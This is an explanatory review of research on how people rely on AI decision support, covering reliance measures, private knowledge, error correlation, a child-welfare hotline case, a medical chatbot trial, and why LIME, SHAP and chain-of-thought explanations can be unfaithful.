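# User involvement in AI decision support: knowledge gaps, misleading explanations and the exchange of reasons

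## How AI advice is given, explained and relied on

AI decision support is the use of an artificial intelligence system to advise a person who makes the final decision. Doctors get suggested diagnoses, loan officers get estimates of who will repay, and recruiters get ranked lists of applicants. Members of the public get similar advice when they ask a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract. The AI is usually good but imperfect, and one reason for keeping a person in charge is that they may notice its mistakes. Designers often add explanations to the advice to make mistakes easier to notice, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this works.

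Suppose a doctor looks at a feverish patient's chest X-ray and leans towards bronchitis. An AI then displays "pneumonia", with a coloured patch over the lower left lung and a sentence about the patient's temperature and white cell count. The doctor considers this and writes down a diagnosis. The X-ray and the patient's record are the case, "pneumonia" is the advice, the patch and the sentence are the explanation, and the doctor's diagnosis is the final decision. The doctor has also examined the patient, and may know things the AI was not given.

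This doctor formed an opinion before seeing the advice. Researchers call this order sequential, and they call it concurrent when the case and the advice appear together. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that many real workplaces have no independent first answer, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Experimenters still mostly prefer the sequential order, because without a first answer they can't tell whether the advice changed the user's mind or matched what the user already thought. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty used the sequential order and four used the concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices, so a result that seems to be about doctors may come from novices.

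### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation gives each factor a weight. For example, it might show that a loan applicant's income counted strongly in their favor and the size of the loan counted slightly against them. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these weights. The weights are shown as highlighted words in a text or as a heat map on an image, like the patch on the X-ray.

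Factor weights suit a user who wonders why the AI gave its answer, but users have other questions too. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a loan-approval task that offered several kinds of explanation, each matched to a question. For "what would have to be different?", a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the applicant's profile that would flip the prediction. A what-if tool lets the user edit the profile and see the new prediction. A decision path lists the sequence of tests that led to the answer ("credit history present, income above this level, so creditworthy"). All of these concern a single case, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model, for instance with a plot of how predictions shift as income rises.

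Two other common kinds are example-based explanations, which show similar past cases, and explanations in words, which language models now write fluently. Explanations in words read like a colleague's reasoning, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. An explanation of any kind can be wrong even when the advice is right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe two ways explanations could help users. If the advice is wrong, an explanation that makes no sense may reveal the error. If the user is wrong, an explanation may draw attention to something they missed. In their example, a child who has only seen big dogs mistakes a tiny one for a rat, then learns better when the AI highlights the dog-like parts of the picture. They also note the risk that users may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence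 and follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

### Two ways to go wrong

Reliance is what the user does with the advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a bank adviser and still decide that taking the advice is the best option available. Raees and Papangelis report that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases, so questionnaires about trust cannot replace records of decisions.

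Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If the first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns, which Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out in full. The informative ones are the four in which the user's first answer and the advice differ:

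| First answer | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | the user accepted a correction |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | the user held firm |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on these rows. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user then corrected the answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept the first answer. A user who judges advice perfectly scores 1 on both. One who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse, so neither measure means much alone.

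The measures leave out cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, since agreement does not show whether the user relied on the AI. As a result, they miss some over-reliance in the ordinary sense. For example, a doctor who wrongly suspects bronchitis and receives the wrong advice "bronchitis" will probably follow it, but RSR excludes this case.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. Half of the participants also saw the words that had weighed most in the AI's prediction. Highlighting these words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance without a matching rise in over-reliance.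 That may be right, but the gain in RAIR is of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and with samples of this size, the data are also consistent with a real fall of several points in RSR.

In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the two measures did move in opposite directions. Explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than factor weights did, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The plausible range for each effect was very wide (the fall in RSR could be from 1 to about 25 points), so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size. The examples seem to have made people generally more willing to move towards the AI's advice, which helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong.

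Designers hope for complementarity, in which the user and AI together are more accurate than either is alone. This is a much stricter test than augmentation, which only requires the user to do better with the AI than without it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementarity is a purely relative standard, so an unskilled person and a poor AI can meet it by performing slightly better together while still performing badly. It also ignores the time and effort needed to achieve the gain, and nobody can check for it until the correct answers are known, long after a doctor, for example, has had to decide.

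### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Most studies report how often the final decisions were right. That figure depends on three quantities. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the user's accuracy when the advice is right, and b the user's accuracy when the advice is wrong. Then

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The formula adds up the two kinds of case, each weighted by how often it occurs. For yes/no decisions, it matches how Schoeffer and colleagues calculate final accuracy, which is the share of decisions where the user followed correct advice plus the share where the user overrode wrong advice. The formula doesn't need an initial answer from the user, so it also works for concurrent advice.

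Suppose that two doctors, Moreno and Lind, work with the same AI, which gives correct advice for 80 of every 100 patients and wrong advice for the other 20. Moreno has a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and so correctly diagnoses 72 of the 80 patients and 6 of the 20. Lind has a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, and so correctly diagnoses 76 of the 80 and 2 of the 20.

| | a | b | Accuracy at p = 0.8 | Accuracy at p = 0.6 |
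|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Lind | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

A hospital that tracked only accuracy would rate Moreno and Lind equally, although Moreno catches three times as many of the AI's errors. Their scores differ when the AI gets worse, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or its mix of patients changes. At p = 0.6, Moreno scores 0.66 and Lind 0.61.

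The table also shows that both doctors do worse than the AI alone at p = 0.8 but better than it at p = 0.6, although neither doctor has improved. To beat the AI, a user must correct more of its errors than they reject right answers, so (1 − p)·b must exceed p·(1 − a). This is harder with a more accurate AI, because it makes fewer errors to correct and gives more right answers that the user might reject. In every 100 patients, Moreno corrects 6 of the better AI's errors and rejects 8 of its right answers. With the worse AI, Moreno corrects 12 errors and rejects 6 right answers.

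How often a user follows the advice is no better a summary than accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a user who follows it in 7. The final accuracy is 100% if those are the same seven cases, but 40% if all three overrides fall on right advice. They also show that a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong will on average never beat an AI that is better than chance, however often the user follows it. This ability shows in the gap between how often a user follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Moreno follows 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. Lind's gap is 5 points, which is close to following the AI blindly.

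RAIR and RSR affect this sum through a and b. For yes/no decisions, and assuming that users keep any answer on which they and the AI agree, a is the user's unaided accuracy plus RAIR times the unaided error rate, and b is unaided accuracy times RSR. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no highlights were right 55.5% of the time unaided. If that held equally for reviews with correct and incorrect advice, a was about 0.69 and b about 0.40. The experimenters had chosen reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, although the AI's normal accuracy was 86%. At that normal accuracy, users who behaved the same way would be right about 65% of the time, far less often than the AI alone. Experimenters often oversample AI errors because b is otherwise hard to measure, but this makes their overall accuracy figures a poor guide to ordinary use.

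In studies that report results separately for right and wrong AI advice, users have not done well on the wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with plain-language explanations, but this difference could easily be chance. The explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, with no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 low-confidence items, of which the AI got 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, the latter gain being too small to distinguish from chance.

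The arithmetic treats a and b as fixed while p changes, but real users adapt. Campagner and colleagues, who analysed seven clinical case studies, describe a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from making corrections they would otherwise make. If b falls as p rises, a better AI brings less improvement than the formula predicts with b held constant.

### The overall record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard summary of the earlier evidence, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). For tasks that involved choosing among set options,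 as decision support mostly does, the second comparison gave g = −0.27. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

The effect of combining people with AI did depend on which performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) across tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored by itself. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since p was 0.73 in both tasks, the difference in combined accuracy comes entirely from a and b. At that p, even users who never reject right advice need a b of at least 0.63 to reach 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize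 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which fits these numbers.

Those experiments mostly predate the spread of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), an update from the same team in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Its results were close to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human checks on their work were small, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Results also varied enormously between experiments in both meta-analyses, and neither average predicts the result at a particular hospital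 or bank.

The update does differ on explanations. Experiments in which the AI explained its advice showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, since those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. Even if the explanations caused the larger gains, a gain over unaided people can come entirely from a higher a, where users accept more correct advice but catch no more errors than before.

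### The legal expectation of human review

Lawmakers and regulators also address whether users can review AI advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for one group of uses, which includes recruitment and credit assessment according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January,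 explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four legal conditions, one of which is that it is intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and so avoid relying primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images fails a different condition, so the chest X-ray system would remain a device however good its explanations. A program that works from symptoms and laboratory values might qualify for the exemption. To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends stating the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider time pressure and the degree of automation. The law requires the software to be intended to allow independent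 review, but sets no minimum for how often doctors must catch a wrong recommendation.

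## What the user knows and what the AI knows

A user needs some sign that a recommendation is wrong in order to correct it. Often the sign is a fact that the AI never received. The doctor with the feverish patient may have learned that the whole family has the same cough, or noticed that the patient looks much sicker than the laboratory values suggest. Such information is private knowledge, the most obvious reason to expect a person to improve on an AI that is more accurate on average.

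### Three differences in knowledge

Rastogi, Liu and colleagues explain in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) that much of what matters in a case is hard to put into a form a model can use. A doctor sees the patient's physical condition, and a judge learns about a defendant by talking to them. The AI's advantage is that it can learn patterns from the decisions of a vast number of people, while a doctor learns mostly from their own cases and those of a few colleagues. The user may also know little about the AI itself, including which facts it received, what its output measures and where it tends to fail.

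Users rely too much on an AI when they follow advice that is wrong because the AI lacks a fact they know. They rely too little on it when it has correctly used a pattern in the data, but they can't see why the advice is right and prefer their own reading. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. If a doctor and an AI both base their judgment on the same shadow on an X-ray, a doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence becomes too confident.

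Users can make mistakes when they don't know what information the AI used. A doctor who doesn't realize that the AI already used the white cell count may count it twice, while one who wrongly assumes that the AI had the patient's travel history may not account for it at all. Users can also misunderstand the output. Rastogi and colleagues describe a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients. Anyone who read its score as a measure of need would have been mistaken even if the tool had predicted every cost correctly.

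### Why averaging wastes private knowledge

Suppose an AI forecasts sales of 100 units for a product. The shop's manager knows that a promotion missing from the AI's data will add 40, so the right forecast is 140. If the manager treats 100 and 140 as two opinions and averages them, the result is 120, which includes only half of the promotion's effect.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naive advice weighting. The user takes a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keeps the weights the same whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. A little algebra shows why no fixed weight works well. Let A be the AI's forecast, and assume that it makes the best possible use of the sales history. The manager's own forecast is A + k + e, where k is the effect of what only the manager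 knows and e is the manager's error in reading the sales history. If the manager's forecast gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, then

final forecast = A + w·k + w·e

The right answer is A + k, so the manager should keep all of k and none of e, but a single weight shrinks both by the same proportion. With the promotion, k is 40, e is 0 and an equal weighting falls 20 short. If a second product has no promotion, and the manager misreads its history and guesses 120 where the AI forecasts 100, an equal weighting gives 110, which is 10 too high. The manager has then followed the AI too closely on the product with the promotion and not closely enough on the other.

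Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend towards naive weighting, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling users which data the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though its inner workings stayed hidden. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

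The same idea suggests asking the manager only how much to add for the promotion, instead of asking for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors with the data that the algorithm also has, and experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage shrinks as people make more random errors in judging their private information. If the promotion is really worth 10 units and the manager adds 40, the forecast is 30 too high. Averaging the algorithm's forecast with the manager's would leave it only 10 too high, because averaging halves the manager's adjustment, but it would also halve an accurate adjustment.

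### When errors cancel out

A user with no special information about the case can still gain from an AI if the two make different mistakes. If the true value is 100, guesses of 120 and 80 average to 100, while two guesses of 120 average to 120. Error correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, is positive if the user and the AI tend to miss in the same direction and negative if they tend to miss in opposite directions.

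*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that the correlation between the user's errors and the AI's matters most when the user does not know how good the AI is. A user who knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in them. Real users seldom know this, because models change and people use them for new tasks. Byun and Wilder prove that a user can still be certain of benefiting, across all the levels of AI quality the user considers possible, if the AI's predictions rise at least somewhat with the truth and its errors have zero or negative correlation with the user's.

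If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is still possible, but only when

γ < δ·n

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the user considers possible (covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together), δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in the user's predictions that is noise. If δ is 0.5, a novice whose predictions are 40% noise can tolerate a γ of up to 0.2, while an expert whose predictions are 10% noise can tolerate only 0.05. Users with good judgement therefore find it hardest to be sure that an AI that makes similar errors will help them. This standard is demanding because it requires a guaranteed gain, and an AI that fails it may still be likely to help.

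Byun and Wilder measured how strongly errors in human forecasts correlate with errors in forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.963, and adding the AI's forecasts by their cautious method did not improve on the best use of the human forecasts alone. Part of this correlation probably comes from the task itself, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. When people and models predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216, and adding the AI's predictions cut the squared error by about 3%.

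Prompts that told the model to reason differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts. In that attempt, a prompt for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments produced a correlation of −0.338 and reduced error by about 6%. The same prompt made the model's own forecasts less accurate. An AI can therefore become more useful to a person while performing worse on its own, and testing the AI alone would not reveal that improvement.

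### Measuring the value of unused information

Correlation does not tell a hospital or a bank how much better its decisions could be. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this directly. They start from the decisions a person already makes and calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from one more piece of information:

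value of new information = best average payoff with the person's decisions and the new information − best average payoff with the person's decisions alone

In their illustration, getting caught in the rain is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. Suppose someone carries an umbrella on 40 days out of 100, of which 20 are wet, and leaves it at home on the other 60, of which 10 are wet. The total loss is 20 × 50 plus 10 × 100, or 2,000, an average of 20 per day. The person then gets a weather app that doesn't help on the umbrella days but flags 12 of the other 60, 9 of which are wet. Taking the umbrella on flagged days cuts the loss over those 60 days from 1,000 to 250. The average falls to 12.50, so the app's information is worth 7.50 per day. If the person had been checking the app all along, their decisions would already reflect its information, and its value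 would be close to zero however accurate it was.

Guo and colleagues used this measure to compare two AIs of nearly equal accuracy in an experiment with 421 people, who guessed house prices alone and then again with an AI's help. Participants saw six facts about each house, two of them labeled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to hold its accuracy down, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. By the researchers' measure, the AI with all six could clearly add more to human guesses. In practice, it reduced people's average error only slightly more, by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96 for the other AI, and the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap.

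The gap widened when the display highlighted the facts that gave the AI something to add to human judgement. With these highlights, the AI that used all six facts cut errors by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 when people saw only ordinary factor weights. The highlights did not have this benefit for the AI that used four facts. The researchers built the difference in knowledge into the task, so the experiment shows that such highlights can help, but not how often they would help in real cases.

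Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to an older experiment in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. Their decisions with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so they left more than half the value of the AI's predictions unused.

### Private knowledge and visible reasoning

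Those users gave the AI's information too little weight. Language models now often display their reasoning with their answers, which might help users see what the AI has considered or missed. It might also persuade them to give their own knowledge too little weight. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people acting as hiring managers.

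Each participant judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the last 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so before the second half. Personality fit also counted most in the formula that generated the correct answers, with a weight of 1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the rating but less accurate than people with it.

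Participants and the AI learned the employer's preferences from the same ten past decisions. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. They got no feedback during the task. One group saw only the advice, another saw a paragraph of reasoning first, and another saw three lines of argument.

The AI's reasoning was sensible but incomplete. In one example, it advised against a candidate with 1 for education and 3 for experience because the employer had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. But the ten past cases also included a hired candidate with 4 for education and 2 for experience, and a rejected one with 4 for both. Hiring the first and rejecting the second makes little sense unless something other than education and experience mattered. Participants knew what that other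 factor was.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without private knowledge | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with private knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain from private knowledge | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People in every group used their private knowledge and became much more accurate. They gained less from it when they saw the AI's reasoning, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.042 for brief and p = 0.002 for extensive reasoning). The evidence that agreement increased during the second half is stronger (p < 0.001 for both). The length of the reasoning made little difference. Since participants had already answered alone and knew exactly what the AI lacked, the result is hard to attribute to laziness about forming an opinion or ignorance of the AI's inputs.

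The smaller gain may be somewhat less worrying than it looks. The gain is accuracy in the second half minus accuracy in the first, so it also shrinks when people do better in the first half. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning did bring modest improvements in the first half, when participants and the AI had the same information, because people followed the more accurate AI more often. The increase in agreement in the second half, when people knew more than the AI, does not depend on the comparison between halves.

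The displayed reasoning was also tidier than what a model produces. The researchers made the extensive version by having a model rewrite the original text as three reasons for the final decision. Raw reasoning often contains doubts and changes of direction, which might have reminded people to use what they knew. The task was also artificial, with a known formula in place of a real employer. About 60% of participants had some hiring experience, but it could not help them much here, and doctors or recruiters working in their own field might respond differently. Participants also could not reply to the AI, for example to ask whether it had considered personality fit. Chen and colleagues suggest studying such exchanges in later experiments.

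### Reminding users what the AI lacks

In an earlier experiment, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues prompted people to think about what a model could not take into account (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2023). They asked 664 people to predict house prices from eight facts and a model's estimate. The model lacked three of these facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Some participants received no reminder of this, some received one at the start, and some also saw the three facts highlighted for every house.

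Participants with a lot of experience of browsing homes had tended to disregard the model. Constant reminders led them to start from its estimate more often and adjust it for the missing facts, but their predictions did not become significantly more accurate. Most people had probably worked out what mattered without help, since they had only eight facts to look at and received feedback on 12 practice houses. In every group, participants made more accurate predictions than the model, and 80% of their written comments mentioned at least one of the facts it lacked.

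A single reminder at the start made less experienced people perform worse, perhaps because it encouraged them to adjust the estimate without showing them how. For example, the type of heating added almost nothing to the facts the model already had, but reminders during practice encouraged inexperienced people to use it anyway. A fact that the AI lacks is worth using only if it changes the answer, and users cannot tell from a list of missing inputs which ones would.

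Later experiments have not settled how much such information helps. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a clear benefit from telling people which data the algorithm used. Chen and colleagues told all participants what the AI lacked, so they couldn't measure whether this helped, but visible reasoning still swayed people.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study these questions in a real workplace. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether reports of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation when the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough. For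 a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, and workers saw incorrect scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores. Workers followed the tool's recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval. They had heard the call, which the tool had not processed, and they could look up the administrative records. The records may have been as useful as the call, because a worker who saw a family's history could notice that a score seemed too low for it. Information available to both the user and the AI can therefore help to expose errors in the AI's inputs.

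The fault was not a controlled experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. "Wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have shown, not wrong about what later happened to a child. Still, these were professionals making real decisions, and the result is more encouraging than most laboratory findings on over-reliance. They achieved it without clearly understanding the tool. Holstein and colleagues describe later interviews in which call workers felt unsure which information the model had and wanted more help understanding how it fitted with their own.

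### When users don't know what to mention

Call workers know which details of a call matter, but a member of the public who describes a pain to a chatbot often doesn't know which details are important. Only the person has the information the AI needs, and recognizing the important parts takes medical expertise that the AI has but the person lacks.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then named the conditions they suspected and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would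 normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

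Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and users added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but omitted their severity, location and frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, argues that users should not have to compose the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

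Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three. Users' final answers included one at least 34 points less often. That drop is larger than the drop of about 26 points from the models' results with the full scenario to their results in conversation, so better questions from the AI would solve only part of the problem. Users had to choose among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, barely better than random picks from the suggestions. One participant cleverly held back a detail and then used it to test the conditions the model proposed.

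The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or less clearly. The conversations also date from autumn 2024, and newer models would probably do better with a complete description. But *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025), which tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, found no overall improvement in newer models, and the best model was right 78% of the time. Bean and colleagues leave open whether stronger models will help real users or only widen the gap between what an AI can do alone and what people achieve with it. When they replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss most of the difficulty real users have.

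## How an explanation comes to be wrong

Users mostly learn what the AI took into account from its explanation, which may itself be wrong. Suppose that the feverish patient does have pneumonia. The X-ray shows a cloudy area in the lower left lung, and the white cell count is high. Advice and explanation can then combine in four ways:

| Advice | Explanation | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|
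| right: pneumonia | correct | "The lower left lung is cloudy and the white cell count is high." |
| right: pneumonia | incorrect | "The upper right lung is cloudy." (It is clear.) |
| wrong: bronchitis | correct | "The patient has coughed for a week, which usually means bronchitis." |
| wrong: bronchitis | incorrect | "Both lungs are clear." |

Wrong advice can have a correct explanation because true and relevant evidence sometimes supports a wrong conclusion. Researchers have mostly studied correct explanations. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier studies by whether the explanation and the advice were correct. It lists ten studies of correct explanations with right advice and ten with wrong advice, but three of incorrect explanations with right advice and four with wrong advice.

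### Plausible and faithful explanations

The table compares explanations with the facts about the patient, but an explanation can also be wrong about the AI. Suppose the AI answered "pneumonia" because of a mark in the corner of the image showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine used for very sick patients. If the explanation cites the cloudy lung, it is true of the patient and plausible to the doctor, but it isn't faithful, because the cloudy lung did not produce the answer. An explanation that cited the mark would be faithful but incorrect, because the mark is no evidence that this patient has pneumonia. It would still be more useful, because the doctor could see that the AI had a bad reason for its answer.

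In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness down into several conditions. Each stated step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, and the explanation must include every important cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that this can't be a strict requirement because a model may itself reason badly.

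### Factor weights computed after the fact

LIME and SHAP work without access to the AI's internal workings. They feed it altered versions of a case, record its predictions and calculate factor weights from the results. The weights are therefore a reconstruction of the AI's behaviour.

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, makes many altered copies of the case and gets the AI's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, often a weighted sum of the factors, and copies closer to the original count for more. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

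sum over all copies z of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

Here f(z) is the AI's prediction for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) is how close the copy is to the original case.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the AI's average prediction, adds the patient's factors one at a time and measures how far each one moves the prediction. A factor's effect depends on which factors were added before it, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order.

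Suppose an AI flags pneumonia if a patient has a shadow on the X-ray, a fever, or both. When a patient has a shadow but no fever, only the shadow matters, because the AI would flag this patient with or without a fever.

If all four combinations of shadow and fever are equally common, the AI flags 75% of patients. Revealing the shadow first raises this to 100%, and the missing fever then changes nothing. Revealing the missing fever first lowers it to 50%, and the shadow then raises it to 100%. Averaged over the two orders, SHAP assigns +37.5 points to the shadow and −12.5 to the missing fever.

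LIME, fitted to the same four combinations, gives the shadow and the fever equal weight if every copy counts equally. If each change to the patient halves a copy's weight, the shadow counts twice as much as the fever. In SHAP, it counts three times as much. The three answers differ even though they concern the same patient and a very simple AI, and all of them give some weight to the fever, which could not have changed the result.

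The −12.5 is calculated correctly, since a missing fever does make a flag less likely across all patients. But it misleads a doctor who takes it to mean that the AI would have responded differently to this patient if there had been a fever. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows a worse case, in which a factor the prediction depends on gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets some credit. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example in which an irrelevant factor gets the largest value. These results concern exact Shapley values, so more computing power wouldn't help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant factors can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of factors, but leaves open how often this happens.

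*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME also adds uncertainty to its explanations by sampling its altered copies. A doctor who sees one set of weights can't tell whether another sample would have given a different set.

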